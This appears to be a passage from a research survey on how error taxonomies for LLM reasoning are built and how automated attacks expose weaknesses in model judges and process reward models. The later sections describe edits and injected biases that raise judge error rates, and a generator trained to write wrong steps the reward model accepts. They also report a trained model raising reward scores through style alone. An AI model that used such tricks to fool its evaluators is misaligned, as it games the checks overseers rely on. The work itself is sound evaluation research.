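The checks therefore support the claim that the eight types are broad enough to cover another model's critiques, but a different team might not arrive at the same eight. Researchers could test this by changing the prompt and the embedding model as well as the critic, and by giving the clusters to people who have never seen the taxonomy.

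### Other ways to draw the groups

ProbeAgent, which studies failures of AI agents at tasks such as editing code and analyzing data, groups failures by cause more directly. A language model explains each failure, and for pairs of uncertain similarity a model judges whether both have the same mechanism. The system links the pairs that match. Links alone cause trouble, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C although A and C have little in common. Huang and colleagues therefore require that

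d_in − d_out ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity within a group, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider, and μ is a margin that the user sets. A group that fails this test is split at its weakest links.

The rule sorted 961 failures into 505 groups. Without it there were 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. On failures kept out of the grouping, a model judge confirmed 91.8 percent of assignments with the rule and 78.0 percent without it, so the smaller groups were more accurate, but they averaged fewer than two failures each. A conventional list of eight categories covers the same failures, and its "incomplete work" category spans 163 of ProbeAgent's groups. The number of "types" found in the same data therefore depends on the granularity of the grouping.

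A group with one member fails the requirement that an error type recur. ProbeAgent tests recurrence by building new tasks that preserve the suspected cause but change the setting, then running the same agent on them. Of the 119 explanations it tested, 48 recurred in none of the new tasks. Only 20 were tested on three or more tasks and recurred in at least two-thirds of them. Researchers could test a candidate reasoning error in the same way, by writing new problems likely to cause it.

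Another method ignores the descriptions and groups items by which models fail on them. Saban (2026), of the evaluation company Patronus AI, did this in *FailureScope* for 1,253 benchmark tasks and 18 models. Clustering by task text left 45.2 percent of the tasks as noise, and only 40 percent of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. When the clustering gave most weight to the pattern of passes and failures, noise fell to 3.0 percent and the share of mixed clusters rose to 86.7 percent. That was the best of six settings, and using the pattern alone left 20.3 percent as noise. Saban also filled many gaps in the data with averages.

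The idea would also apply to verifiers. Researchers could record which judges missed each error and group errors with similar records, whatever their topic. This would fit the aim of having categories whose members a judge tends to catch or miss together. The method would require running many judges on the same errors, and it could not sort the errors that every judge missed into types, because their records would be identical.

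### Errors that do not cluster

Clustering favors errors that resemble each other, but judges may handle dissimilar errors worst. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 solutions by high-school students with 224 by language models on the same 14 problems. The scores given by Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the experts' by two points or more on 28.7 percent of the students' solutions and 12.8 percent of the models'.

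The students' errors also formed looser clusters. Mao and colleagues embedded the flawed passages and computed the silhouette score, which is higher when items lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. The score was 0.33 for the students' errors and 0.52 for the models' errors. This correlation comes from a small set of problems and does not show that loosely clustered errors cause bad grading. Still, anyone who develops a clustering method on model-written errors will probably overestimate how well it works on less familiar errors.

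A more direct check is whether a method recovers known patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school-mathematics skills and exam subjects in which older models often failed. One method that only prompted a language model came close to recovering the known patterns, but an established clustering method did not, even though these patterns were topics, which clustering should find more easily than mechanisms. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) also reports low agreement in text generation between classic clustering and the issue types that human annotators drew up.

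Some clustering methods hide the failures that fit no cluster well. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in groups, sorted 700 free-text descriptions of failures into 16 clusters with k-means, which puts every item in a cluster, however poorly it fits. HDBSCAN sets poorly fitting items aside. In ProbeLLM, they made up 31.7 to 50.5 percent of the failures, depending on the model tested.

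Noise is in effect a residual category, and searching it for rare types takes relatively little reading. Suppose that 43 of the 4,300 noise descriptions in GRACE belong to one unnamed type. That is too few to form a cluster, but someone who reads 300 noise descriptions at random would expect to find about three of the 43 and would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A random sample of 300 from all the flagged errors would contain 0.4 on average. Much of the noise will be vague critiques, false alarms and errors that fit two types at once, so a reader has to check the original step each time.

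A rare type can end up in a large cluster instead of the noise. In GRACE, a rare inference error described as "the conclusion does not follow" would have been grouped into the cluster of 10,700. A search therefore also has to include the largest clusters, especially the descriptions farthest from their centers, and the critic may have to describe those errors again in more detail.

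## Can a language model name error types that nobody listed?

Clustering by embedding groups errors whose descriptions use similar words. A language model can instead read the descriptions and decide which ones describe the same mistake. Both approaches begin with open-ended annotation, which means writing free-text notes on what went wrong. Qualitative researchers do this by hand and call it open coding. The procedures for reducing thousands of these notes to a short list of types differ mainly in how easily they can undo an early decision.

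### How accurate are the notes?

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* measured the quality of the notes separately from the grouping. The researchers collected 297 failures of four open-weight models from 12 datasets, on tasks such as school mathematics, translation and answering questions from retrieved documents. They wrote down what had gone wrong in each, then gave a language model the task, the reference answer and the failed response, and asked it to name the most important issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the model's description matched the human one. On 50 cases that a person also judged, strong models agreed with the person 85 to 90 percent of the time.

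GPT-4o's description matched in 66 percent of cases. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 69 percent, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 31 percent. GPT-4o's rate was 88 percent on 17 school mathematics problems and 19 percent on 21 questions from lifestyle forums.

Some mismatches between the human notes and the models' descriptions are harmless. In one case, a human noted that the response had hit its length limit, and GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete, which was also true. More seriously, the models oversimplified unexpected problems. One question was ambiguous, and the response and the reference correctly answered different readings of it, but GPT-4o reported only that the response lacked a term from the reference. If this pattern is general, unusual errors are more likely than common ones to get a familiar description, which makes it harder to find missing types because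 the search depends on recognizing unusual errors.

### Adding notes one at a time

The same paper groups the notes by cumulative assignment. The model creates the first type from the first note, then checks each later note against the current list of types. If the note fits an existing type, that type's count goes up by one. Otherwise, the model writes a name and a short description for a new type, which should be fine-grained but applicable to other cases. The taxonomy in *Reasoning Jury* grew in much the same way, but with a merging step at the end. The method here has no merging step, and each type keeps the description the model wrote for its first note.

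The result can therefore depend on the order of the notes. Suppose that a model has written these five about flawed proofs:

1. Shows that a number differs from a bound, then concludes that it lies below the bound.
2. Shows that a function is never zero, then concludes that it is positive.
3. Divides by x − y without ruling out x = y.
4. Uses the theorem to prove one of its own steps.
5. Proves the claim for even n and ignores odd n.

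| Order of processing | Resulting types |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | "Treats 'not equal' as an inequality in one direction" (notes 1, 2); "Divides by a quantity that may be zero" (3); "Assumes the conclusion" (4); "Leaves out a case" (5) |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | "Leaves out a case" (5, 3, 2, 1); "Assumes the conclusion" (4) |

In the second order, note 5 becomes the first example of a broad type. Note 3 joins it because its proof does leave out a case, x = y. Notes 2 and 1 also join, since their proofs ignore negative functions and numbers above the bound. Each decision is sensible, yet the result is four types in the first order and two in the second. Only the first list has a type for confusing "not equal" with "less than".

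The adjusted Rand index measures how well two such groupings agree. Count the pairs of notes that share a type: a pairs in the first grouping, b in the second, and P in both, out of N pairs altogether. The index is

(P − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N),

which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for random ones. In the example N = 10, a = 1, b = 6 and P = 1, so the index is (1 − 0.6)/(3.5 − 0.6), or 0.14.

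GPT-4o's groupings of the real failures also averaged 0.14 against the human groupings. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a difference in granularity alone can produce a score this low. In a dataset of pizza orders, for instance, the human annotator had separate types for wrong toppings and wrong variables, and the model merged them into "Entity Mislabeling". Inaccurate notes explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. On school mathematics, where 88 percent of the notes were right, the index was only 0.04, although 17 problems are too few to prove much.

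The procedure did much better on artificial data. The researchers made up a set of issues and had GPT-4o reword each one many times, so every note had a definite correct type. Cumulative assignment scored 0.73 on these notes. Giving GPT-4o all the notes in a single prompt avoids the founding problem. This worked perfectly for 100 artificial notes, but the index fell to 0.05 for 1,000.

Most of the error types it reported are specific to one task. For a system that rewrites toxic sentences politely, they include answering the sentence instead of rewriting it, and switching from Russian to English. A general list of reasoning errors would not contain these, and there is little reason to add them.

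Anyone who uses cumulative assignment to extend a taxonomy should run it with the notes in several random orders. "Assumes the conclusion" appears in both lists above, so it is a more reliable find than a type that depends on which note came first. The published scores are averages of three runs with different random seeds, which do not isolate the effect of order.

### Revising the whole list

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, let the model rewrite its list of error types as it reads. Their procedure, ErrorMap, produced the taxonomy ErrorAtlas from the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets covering reasoning, medicine, tables, code and software tool use. The team sampled about 10 percent of the failures, roughly 7,000, and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for every step.

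For each failure, gpt-oss-120b gets the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the failed response against each requirement. It then picks out the first major error, summarizes it, and gives it a short title.

The next stage uses only the titles and their counts. The model reads a batch of up to 500 titles and drafts at most 25 categories. With each further batch, it can rename, merge, remove or add categories. After a final review, it assigns every title to one category. The procedure then repeats within each category to produce subcategories, down to a third level.

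The model can later split a broad category from the first batch, so an early decision does less damage than in cumulative assignment. The result still depends somewhat on the order of the batches, because the model revises the draft list without access to the earlier titles. It cannot check whether a merger that suits the new batch would hide a distinction in an old one.

ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues single out two as common but little studied:

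- Missing Required Element, for responses that omit something the task asked for, makes up 15.6 percent of the failures and occurs in 82 of the 83 models.
- Specification Misinterpretation, for responses that misunderstand the task, makes up 11.5 percent.

The ErrorAtlas team reports that earlier taxonomies hardly mention omitted details, except in work on information retrieval. Question misinterpretation is less new, since a hand-made error list for the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro already had "question understanding errors" and *LLMEval-Fair* has a category for misunderstandings. ErrorAtlas adds an estimate of how common such failures are across many tasks.

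The estimate also depends on the tasks. On three difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), omitted elements account for 8 percent of errors and misinterpretation for 6 percent, compared with 35 percent for logical errors. Several of the other categories, such as formatting errors and unjustified refusals, concern the response rather than the reasoning behind it.

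The lower levels are more useful for testing a proof verifier. Under Logical Reasoning Error, ErrorMap created "Incorrect Base/Inductive Step" and "Inequality Misuse". The false claim about polynomial roots might fit "Inequality Misuse", which describes the mistake more precisely than "logical error" but is still broader than confusing "not equal" with "less than".

### Merging small lists under a cap

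A third procedure, map and reduce, splits the notes into chunks, makes a list for each chunk (the map step) and merges the lists (the reduce step). Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* to study AI agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. A different team wrote *Reasoning Jury*.

The researchers ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, which produced 2,790 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent searched for, read and concluded. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with one local goal. Two language models proposed spans that contained harmful errors, and human experts confirmed, corrected or added to the proposals. Seven experts spent more than 300 hours each on this work.

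Three language models then explained in free text why each confirmed span was wrong. Short keywords from the explanations, 4,631 after cleaning, became the material for the taxonomy. The researchers shuffled them, divided them into 58 chunks of up to 80, and fixed the number of types at every step:

| Step | Lists produced | Types per list | Types in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 58 | 10 | 580 |
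| First merger | 6 | about 18–25 | about 108–150 |
| Second merger | 2 | about 14–20 | about 28–40 |
| Third merger | 1 | 12–18 | 12–18 |

People revised the last list by hand. For example, they merged "unsupported claim" and "unverified submission" into Unsupported Commitment, and separated failing to check a source from using the wrong source. The final taxonomy has 18 types in six families.

The last merger could return at most 18 types, whatever the data contained, and the hand revision started from its output, so the count of 18 is not a finding about agents. A higher limit would very likely have produced a longer list from the same keywords.

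A cap also determines which types are lost. Suppose that 58 of the 4,631 keywords describe one unlisted mechanism. After shuffling, each chunk of 80 keywords contains one of them on average. A chunk can produce only ten types, so in most chunks that keyword will be merged into a more common type. In GRACE's clustering pipeline, 50 similar descriptions were enough to form a cluster, so a mechanism with 58 could have formed its own. Grouping related keywords before chunking would help, but it would bring back the faults of clustering.

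ErrorMap also caps the number of categories. Its prompt sets a target of 25 but permits fewer. The cap applies separately at each level, so a three-level tree can have up to 25³, or 15,625, types at the bottom. The prompt requires names of at most five words that refer to general capabilities, not subject matter. Such instructions set the granularity before the model has seen any errors.

Even with a tight cap, Wang, Feng and colleagues ended up with types with no obvious counterpart in ErrorAtlas or the GRACE taxonomy. Two are Constraint Relaxation and Overanchoring Error. Judging by the names, the first means dropping a condition of the task, and the second means sticking too firmly to an early guess.

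One of their cases shows why a verifier might miss errors of this kind. An agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of conditions. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking them, then called the match a strong candidate, and later used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the judges tested flagged only this last mix-up. The commitment that led to it came several spans earlier and resembled ordinary exploration.

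The types also help predict what judges miss, because each type seems to group errors that a judge tends to catch or miss together. Model judges that simply read the whole trajectory found some explicit errors but had trouble with unchecked sources, misread constraints and unsupported commitments.

### Types that have to predict something

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) made prediction part of their method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy). They use it to find reasoning traits, not necessarily errors, that distinguish two models.

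An annotating model, Llama 3.3 70B, starts with two reasoning traces on the same question, one from each of the two models being compared, and lists the differences. It then annotates 40 more pairs, recording either whether each trait occurs in a trace or how many sentences show it. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each trait a weight, uses these records to predict which model wrote a trace. When a prediction about a new pair is wrong, the annotator receives the pair with the correct labels and proposes more traits. The process ends when the list has not changed for 20 iterations in a row, or when the process has used twice as many samples as the training set contains. Chen and colleagues gave the compared models code names such as "Omelet" so that the annotator could not guess traits from a model's reputation.

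The study used 24,444 traces from 12 open-weight models on science, mathematics and code. When two models differed substantially in size, origin or specialty, LOT identified which one wrote an unseen trace with 80 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the models differed in size, LOT was on average 11.7 percent more accurate than a fixed list of reasoning behaviors written by researchers.

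Some of its traits were missing from that list. Two text-only models "visualized" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. Seed-Coder, a model trained to reason about code, wrote Python functions to solve 20 percent of the problems in a mathematics set. Other traits are closer to errors. Small models re-evaluated the same information repeatedly, or switched between scientific theories without committing to one.

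Both habits were more common in the wrong answers of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Chen and colleagues tested whether such habits do harm by having four small models summarize their reasoning, edit the summary to remove harmful steps and add helpful ones, expand it again, and answer from the result. Three of the models improved their accuracy on GPQA, with overall gains of 3.3 to 5.7 percent. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost more accuracy from the summarizing than it gained from the edits.

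The test exposes labels that the annotator applies at random, because such labels cannot predict anything. It does not guarantee that the other labels are accurate. If Llama tended to apply "redundant evaluation" to any long trace, the label could still identify a model that writes long traces.

LOT will also miss any error that both models make equally often, because such an error doesn't help identify which model wrote the text. And it can stop early because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the method drives it to find more traits once a few are enough to tell two models apart.

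These limits matter less if researchers predict whether a judge accepted a known error rather than which model wrote a trace. An annotator would compare errors the judge missed with errors it caught, propose differences, and keep those that predict the judge's verdict on new errors. These differences would be good candidates for error types that the judge tends to miss. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and it would need a pool of confirmed errors, including both missed and caught ones.

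### Vague labels, invented errors and the choice of annotator

A short label can discard the part of a note that matters. In one of ErrorMap's examples, a model had to solve

a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001

in positive integers. It assumed that a is the largest of the three numbers, tried a = 12 and a = 11, found 10, 10, 1, and stopped without trying a = 9. It then gave only one of the three possible orders as its final answer. The annotator's analysis recorded both faults, but its title was "Incomplete solution set".

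Ashury-Tahan and colleagues list this example under Missing Required Element, next to a response that left out a drug's inactive ingredients. The unchecked cases are a gap in the argument that a proof verifier has to catch, but the category doesn't distinguish this gap from other omissions. Passing the full summaries to the grouping stage would preserve the distinction but require much longer prompts.

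Model annotators also invent explanations. In one test from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. One response failed to match because it gave a name in English and the reference had it in Russian. GPT-4o blamed extra information in the response, although extra text cannot remove a match. The prompt was written as if there were an issue to find, which encourages this kind of answer. ErrorMap's prompt lets the annotator leave the fields empty if it finds no error. Wang, Feng and colleagues went further and had experts confirm each error before models wrote the explanations that went into the taxonomy. This makes it less likely that an entire type rests on nonexistent errors, but a model can still give the wrong reason for a real one.

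Checks by another model support ErrorMap's results, but only weakly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 91 percent of ErrorMap's analyses of single failures, compared with the two-thirds that matched human notes in the other study. The studies used different data and different tests. A judge only has to find an explanation acceptable, whereas a match requires the annotator to find the same fault that a person found independently. In a second check, Qwen had to choose between the assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92 percent of the time. This shows that the categories are distinguishable, but the check could not reveal a missing type because "neither" was not an option.

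Reruns give better evidence. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the annotation prompt and compared 100 pairs of titles by hand. In 25 percent of the pairs, the titles referred to different errors. In the rest, they differed only in how specific or complete they were. The final taxonomy was more stable than the individual annotations. A rerun with a reworded prompt and a sample of 15 percent of failures produced counterparts to 15 of the 17 original categories and two new categories.

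Some of those matches seem generous, judging by the names. The team paired "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", and "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling". Without these two matches, 13 of the 17 categories (76 percent) recur.

A rerun with a smaller Qwen model and a 5 percent sample recovered only 9 of the 17 error types. It missed "Factual Error", a familiar type that accounts for nearly 6 percent of the failures. The model and the sample size both changed, so the rerun can't show which was responsible. It does show that a type's absence from a model-written list is poor evidence that the type is rare.

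Chen and colleagues report that LOT's lists from five random seeds converge to similar traits after enough iterations. All five runs used the same annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, so a trait that Llama cannot recognize would be missing from every list.

### Sorting by hand

People can do the same work without a model. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four reasoning models predict the output of 427 Python programs, with 12 inputs for each program. The correct answers came from running the programs. The models failed in about 1,700 of 20,496 cases.

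Three of the researchers independently recorded where each failed trace first departed from the real execution, and why. Three others reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. All six then used open card sorting, which means they grouped similar cases first and named the groups afterward. This produced nine categories: computation errors, indexing errors, control flow errors, skipped statements, misreported final output, misread input, misjudged built-in functions, hallucination, and lack of verification.

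Card sorting is less sensitive to order than cumulative assignment, because a card can move to another pile at any time. It can also produce very precise subtypes. For example, "Loop Direction Mix-up" covers a case in which Claude 4 Sonnet treated a loop from −11 to 0 in steps of −1 as if it ran through −11, −10 and so on up to −1. Such a loop never runs, because its steps lead away from 0. No top-level category in ErrorAtlas is as specific.

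But hand-made categories can be vague too. The ninth category, "Lack of Fact Verification/Logic Following", combines at least two mechanisms. Computation errors make up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. Agreeing on one list by consensus also doesn't measure how often separate teams would agree. As evidence that at least one category is useful, Abdollahi and colleagues report that giving the models help from a tool corrected 58 percent of the computation errors in their test.

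Sorting errors with a model takes less effort than sorting them by hand. ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 calls to gpt-oss-120b and three hours to sort some 7,000 failures, roughly four times as many as the six researchers sorted. For GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap's categories were similar to those in an existing hand-made list. ErrorMap produced five categories and people had produced four, with two of ErrorMap's corresponding to one of theirs. The people had also left 10 percent of the errors under "other", a category ErrorMap's list didn't have. Someone would have to read those errors to tell whether they fit ErrorMap's categories or the model forced them into the nearest one.

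## What do automated attacks on the judge add?

The methods described so far depend on errors that models happened to make, so finding rare types takes a lot of reading. In an automated attack, also called red-teaming, a language model (the attacker) writes the test material by altering existing solutions. A judge evaluates the results, and the attacker keeps the alterations that cause the judge to make mistakes. Once a rare flaw is known, the attacker can produce a hundred examples of it, enough to measure how often the judge accepts them.

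### Biases and missed flaws

Attacks on judges can reveal two weaknesses that are easy to confuse. A judge has a bias if a feature irrelevant to correctness changes its verdict, for example if it prefers the longer of two equally good proofs. A judge misses a flaw if it still accepts an argument after an attack has made the argument invalid. Only missed flaws can add types to a taxonomy of reasoning errors. A bias helps explain why a judge accepts a wrong solution, whatever error the solution contains.

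Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two process reward models for both weaknesses. They took solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where each solution goes wrong, and had GPT-4o edit them. Four kinds of edit changed only the style, by rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering within a step. Four others damaged the solution or its fit with the question. The table gives the average change in score.

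| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The four edits of style | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A judge can therefore be almost unaffected by style and still miss flaws. It is less clear which model misses which flaws. The paper's text describes the Skywork model as better at detecting a mismatched question, but the averages suggest the opposite. Some small changes may also be harmless. An added assumption does little damage if the rest of the solution never uses it, and a solution's score cannot fall much if it is already low.

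A search could find large effects of style even if the average effect is small. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores from a smaller Skywork reward model, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain depended on style. The other 57 percent remained, although the trained model never solved more than about 4 percent of its training problems. Many of the reworded solutions probably contain flaws that the reward model misses, but the study did not sort them by error type.

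### How BiasScope extends a list of biases

Early tests of judges used fixed lists. CALM, a 2024 framework by Ye and colleagues, measured how strongly known biases distorted a judge's verdicts. Like LensBench, it covered only what was on its list. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a list only as a starting point.

Their system, BiasScope, works with pairs of responses to the same question, one better than the other. It begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for long responses or for appeals to authority, and repeats five steps:

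1. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites each worse response so that it displays a randomly chosen bias from the list, and tries to leave its answer unchanged.
2. The judge under test picks the better response in each pair and explains its choice.
3. When the judge picks the wrong response, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias behind each one and merges near-duplicates.
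5. The teacher applies each new candidate to a second dataset, JudgeBench. The candidate joins the list if it raises the judge's error rate there.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One response in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong, so a judge that guesses has an error rate of 50 percent. Lai and colleagues ran at most four rounds on each of seven small open-weight judges.

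| Judge | Biases kept | Error rate, original pairs | Average error rate, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

On average the error rate rose by 6.9 points, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had originally done best.

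These counts overstate the number of separate biases. The 14 for Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was on the starting list. They also include "educational value bias" and "educational bias" as separate entries, as well as "action bias" and "actionable information bias".

The rule for keeping a candidate is also lenient, because any increase in the error rate is enough. "Moral licensing" raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the original pairs varied as much between rounds. A candidate with no effect would pass roughly half the time. This may partly explain why the weakest judge, whose accuracy was near chance, has the longest list. Lai and colleagues interpret the stronger models' shorter lists as a sign of more stable judgments.

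The rewritten responses are also compared only with the originals. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes opposite preferences, for both simple and complex explanations and for both concise and elaborate responses. If rewriting in either direction raises the error rate, perhaps any rewriting by a much larger model makes a wrong response more convincing. A comparison with responses that the teacher had reworded without adding a bias would settle this.

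Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. Rewriting seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one, since the two responses in a pair gave the same answer in 8.5 percent of rewritten pairs, compared with 6.6 percent of the originals. Length mattered much more. On another benchmark, RewardBench, rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, but cutting the rewritten responses to about their original length lowered it to 27.9 percent. Mistral's error rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 percent with rewriting and fell to 36.1 percent after the cuts. Cutting a response may also remove its conclusion, so this test probably understates the effect of the other biases. Even so, extra length seems to account for much of the increase.

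The number of biases found depends on the teacher as well as the judge. For the same Llama judge, BiasScope kept 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with gpt-oss-120b and 9 with gpt-oss-20b. Two other choices mattered less. For Qwen2.5-7B, the count fell from 27 to 25 without the deeper explanations in step 3, and to 21 when the researchers tested all candidates at the end instead of after each round. More data also yielded more biases. In a single round for Mistral, a quarter of a set of about 9,000 pairs yielded 12 biases and the full set yielded 27.

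One result suggests that some of the biases aren't just artifacts of the procedure. Lai and colleagues replaced the seven starting biases with five social ones, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three judges. All three resulting lists again included preferences for length and complexity, but almost no social biases. However, every run used the same teacher, so its tendencies could have shaped all of these lists.

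Nearly all of BiasScope's entries describe presentation or the judge's habits, and it was not built to find types of reasoning error. "Fallacy-oversight bias", one of the original seven, is the tendency to look only at the conclusion and ignore fallacies in the reasoning behind it. It covers missed flaws in general, without specifying which ones. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a case in which the judge mistook two trial-division programs for the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method of listing primes. That is a mistake in the judge's own reasoning about one pair of programs, so it hardly counts as a bias.

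### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to write ten variants of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in total. They kept the 1,341 variants on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong response in both presentation orders. Four annotators then removed 163 pairs in which the two responses were equivalent, which left 1,178.

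Five stronger models from 2024 and 2025 made many more errors on this set than on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7 to 74.7 percent, DeepSeek-V3's from 37.4 to 67.5, Kimi K2's from 27.4 to 56.0, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 23.4 to 47.5. The most robust model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rose from 11.9 to 20.4 percent. Biases found in a very small model therefore seem to transfer to much larger ones.

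The average rise of 25.9 points includes the effect of the filter as well as the effect of the biases. The filter kept only pairs that Qwen3-32B had misjudged, and many of these may come from questions that were hard before anyone rewrote the responses. A fairer baseline would be the error rate on the original versions of the pairs it kept. JudgeBench-Pro is useful as a hard test, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often these biases mislead a judge in ordinary use.

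### Changing the suspected cause

An explanation of why a judge went wrong can be plausible but false. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with reward models that give each response a single score. GPT-4o read pairs of responses to the same prompt and named behaviors, such as giving the answer first, that might explain why one scored higher. Another model then added the behavior to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passed if adding the behavior raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

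Across three reward models, 75 to 79 percent of GPT-4o's explanations described the higher-scored response better than the lower-scored one, but only 35 to 38 percent passed both edits. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, about 25 percent would have passed. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that passed, which raised the pass rate to between 38 and 48 percent.

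The team used the trained explainer to look for biases in one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. They started with 50 response pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with human raters about the pair. GPT-5.5 grouped the surviving explanations into six candidate mechanisms:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
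- restating the user's own context
- adding neighboring topics that nobody asked about
- stronger, more decisive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

These are again biases and not reasoning errors, although the last comes close because a confidence range with no basis in the evidence is an unsupported claim, which the reward model favored here. Fifty pairs are also too few to find rare biases.

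The same kind of test would work for reasoning flaws, and it would give stronger evidence than a description of the errors a judge missed. Those errors may differ from the ones it caught in topic, length and tone as well as in mechanism, and an annotator who reads them afterward cannot tell which difference mattered. An experimenter can test each difference by changing it and holding the others fixed.

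To test whether a judge notices when a proof confuses "not equal" with "less than", an experimenter could collect 100 sound proofs that some quantity lies below a bound and make two altered copies of each. In the flawed copy, the crucial passage shows only that the quantity does not equal the bound, but the conclusion, length and tone stay the same. In the reworded copy, the passage makes the same valid argument in different words. If the judge accepts 90 of the originals, 88 of the reworded proofs and 80 of the flawed ones, then rewording alone reduces acceptances by two, and the flaw reduces them by only eight more. A judge that always noticed the flaw would accept none of the flawed proofs.

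It is hard to edit one feature of a response without changing others. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asked why waves are always on land, and the edit was supposed to add a question about which kind of wave the user meant. The editing model replaced an irrelevant question about the moon with this one. The score rose by about 2.5 points, but removing the irrelevant question may account for some of the gain. With proofs, someone also has to confirm that the altered step is invalid, since a clumsy edit can leave the argument sound or introduce a second error.

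An intervention can only test a flaw that somebody already suspects. Suspected flaws have to come from reading, clustering, open-ended annotation, or an automated attacker that invents them.

### Generators of wrong steps

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained such an attacker. A generator takes a correct step from a solution in MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewrites it. A process reward model then labels the result correct or incorrect. Both are copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The generator gets

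- +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts,
- 0 for a wrong step that it rejects,
- −1 for a step that is still correct.

The reward model gets +1 for a correct label and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator and the reward model are trained in turns, so as the reward model gets better at catching one kind of error, the generator has to find others.

On a problem about rolling dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rules, and toward the end it averaged probabilities without the weights they needed. The trained reward model also caught natural errors, such as a step in a calculus solution where the solver canceled a common factor that equals zero at the point in question but still reached the right answer. An earlier process reward model had accepted this step.

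Juneja and colleagues report that guiding other models through problems with their reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the best earlier process reward model. A simple average of the results in their main table gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They generated many errors but describe them through examples and do not sort them into types, so the study adds nothing to a taxonomy.

Other attacks use error types chosen beforehand, so they cannot add new ones. The generator in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) writes misleading wrong answers from preset categories, and Tiwari and colleagues chose their eight kinds of edit before testing.

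The best candidate for a new type came from reading the errors that Juneja and colleagues' trained reward model still missed. The model repeatedly accepted steps that invoke a theorem without checking its conditions. One solution applied the Alternating Series Test to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. Another used Jensen's inequality outside the region where the function is concave. The `logging.shutdown()` case is similar because the program used a function outside the conditions in its documentation. If these errors belong to the same type, that type occurs in code as well as in mathematics.

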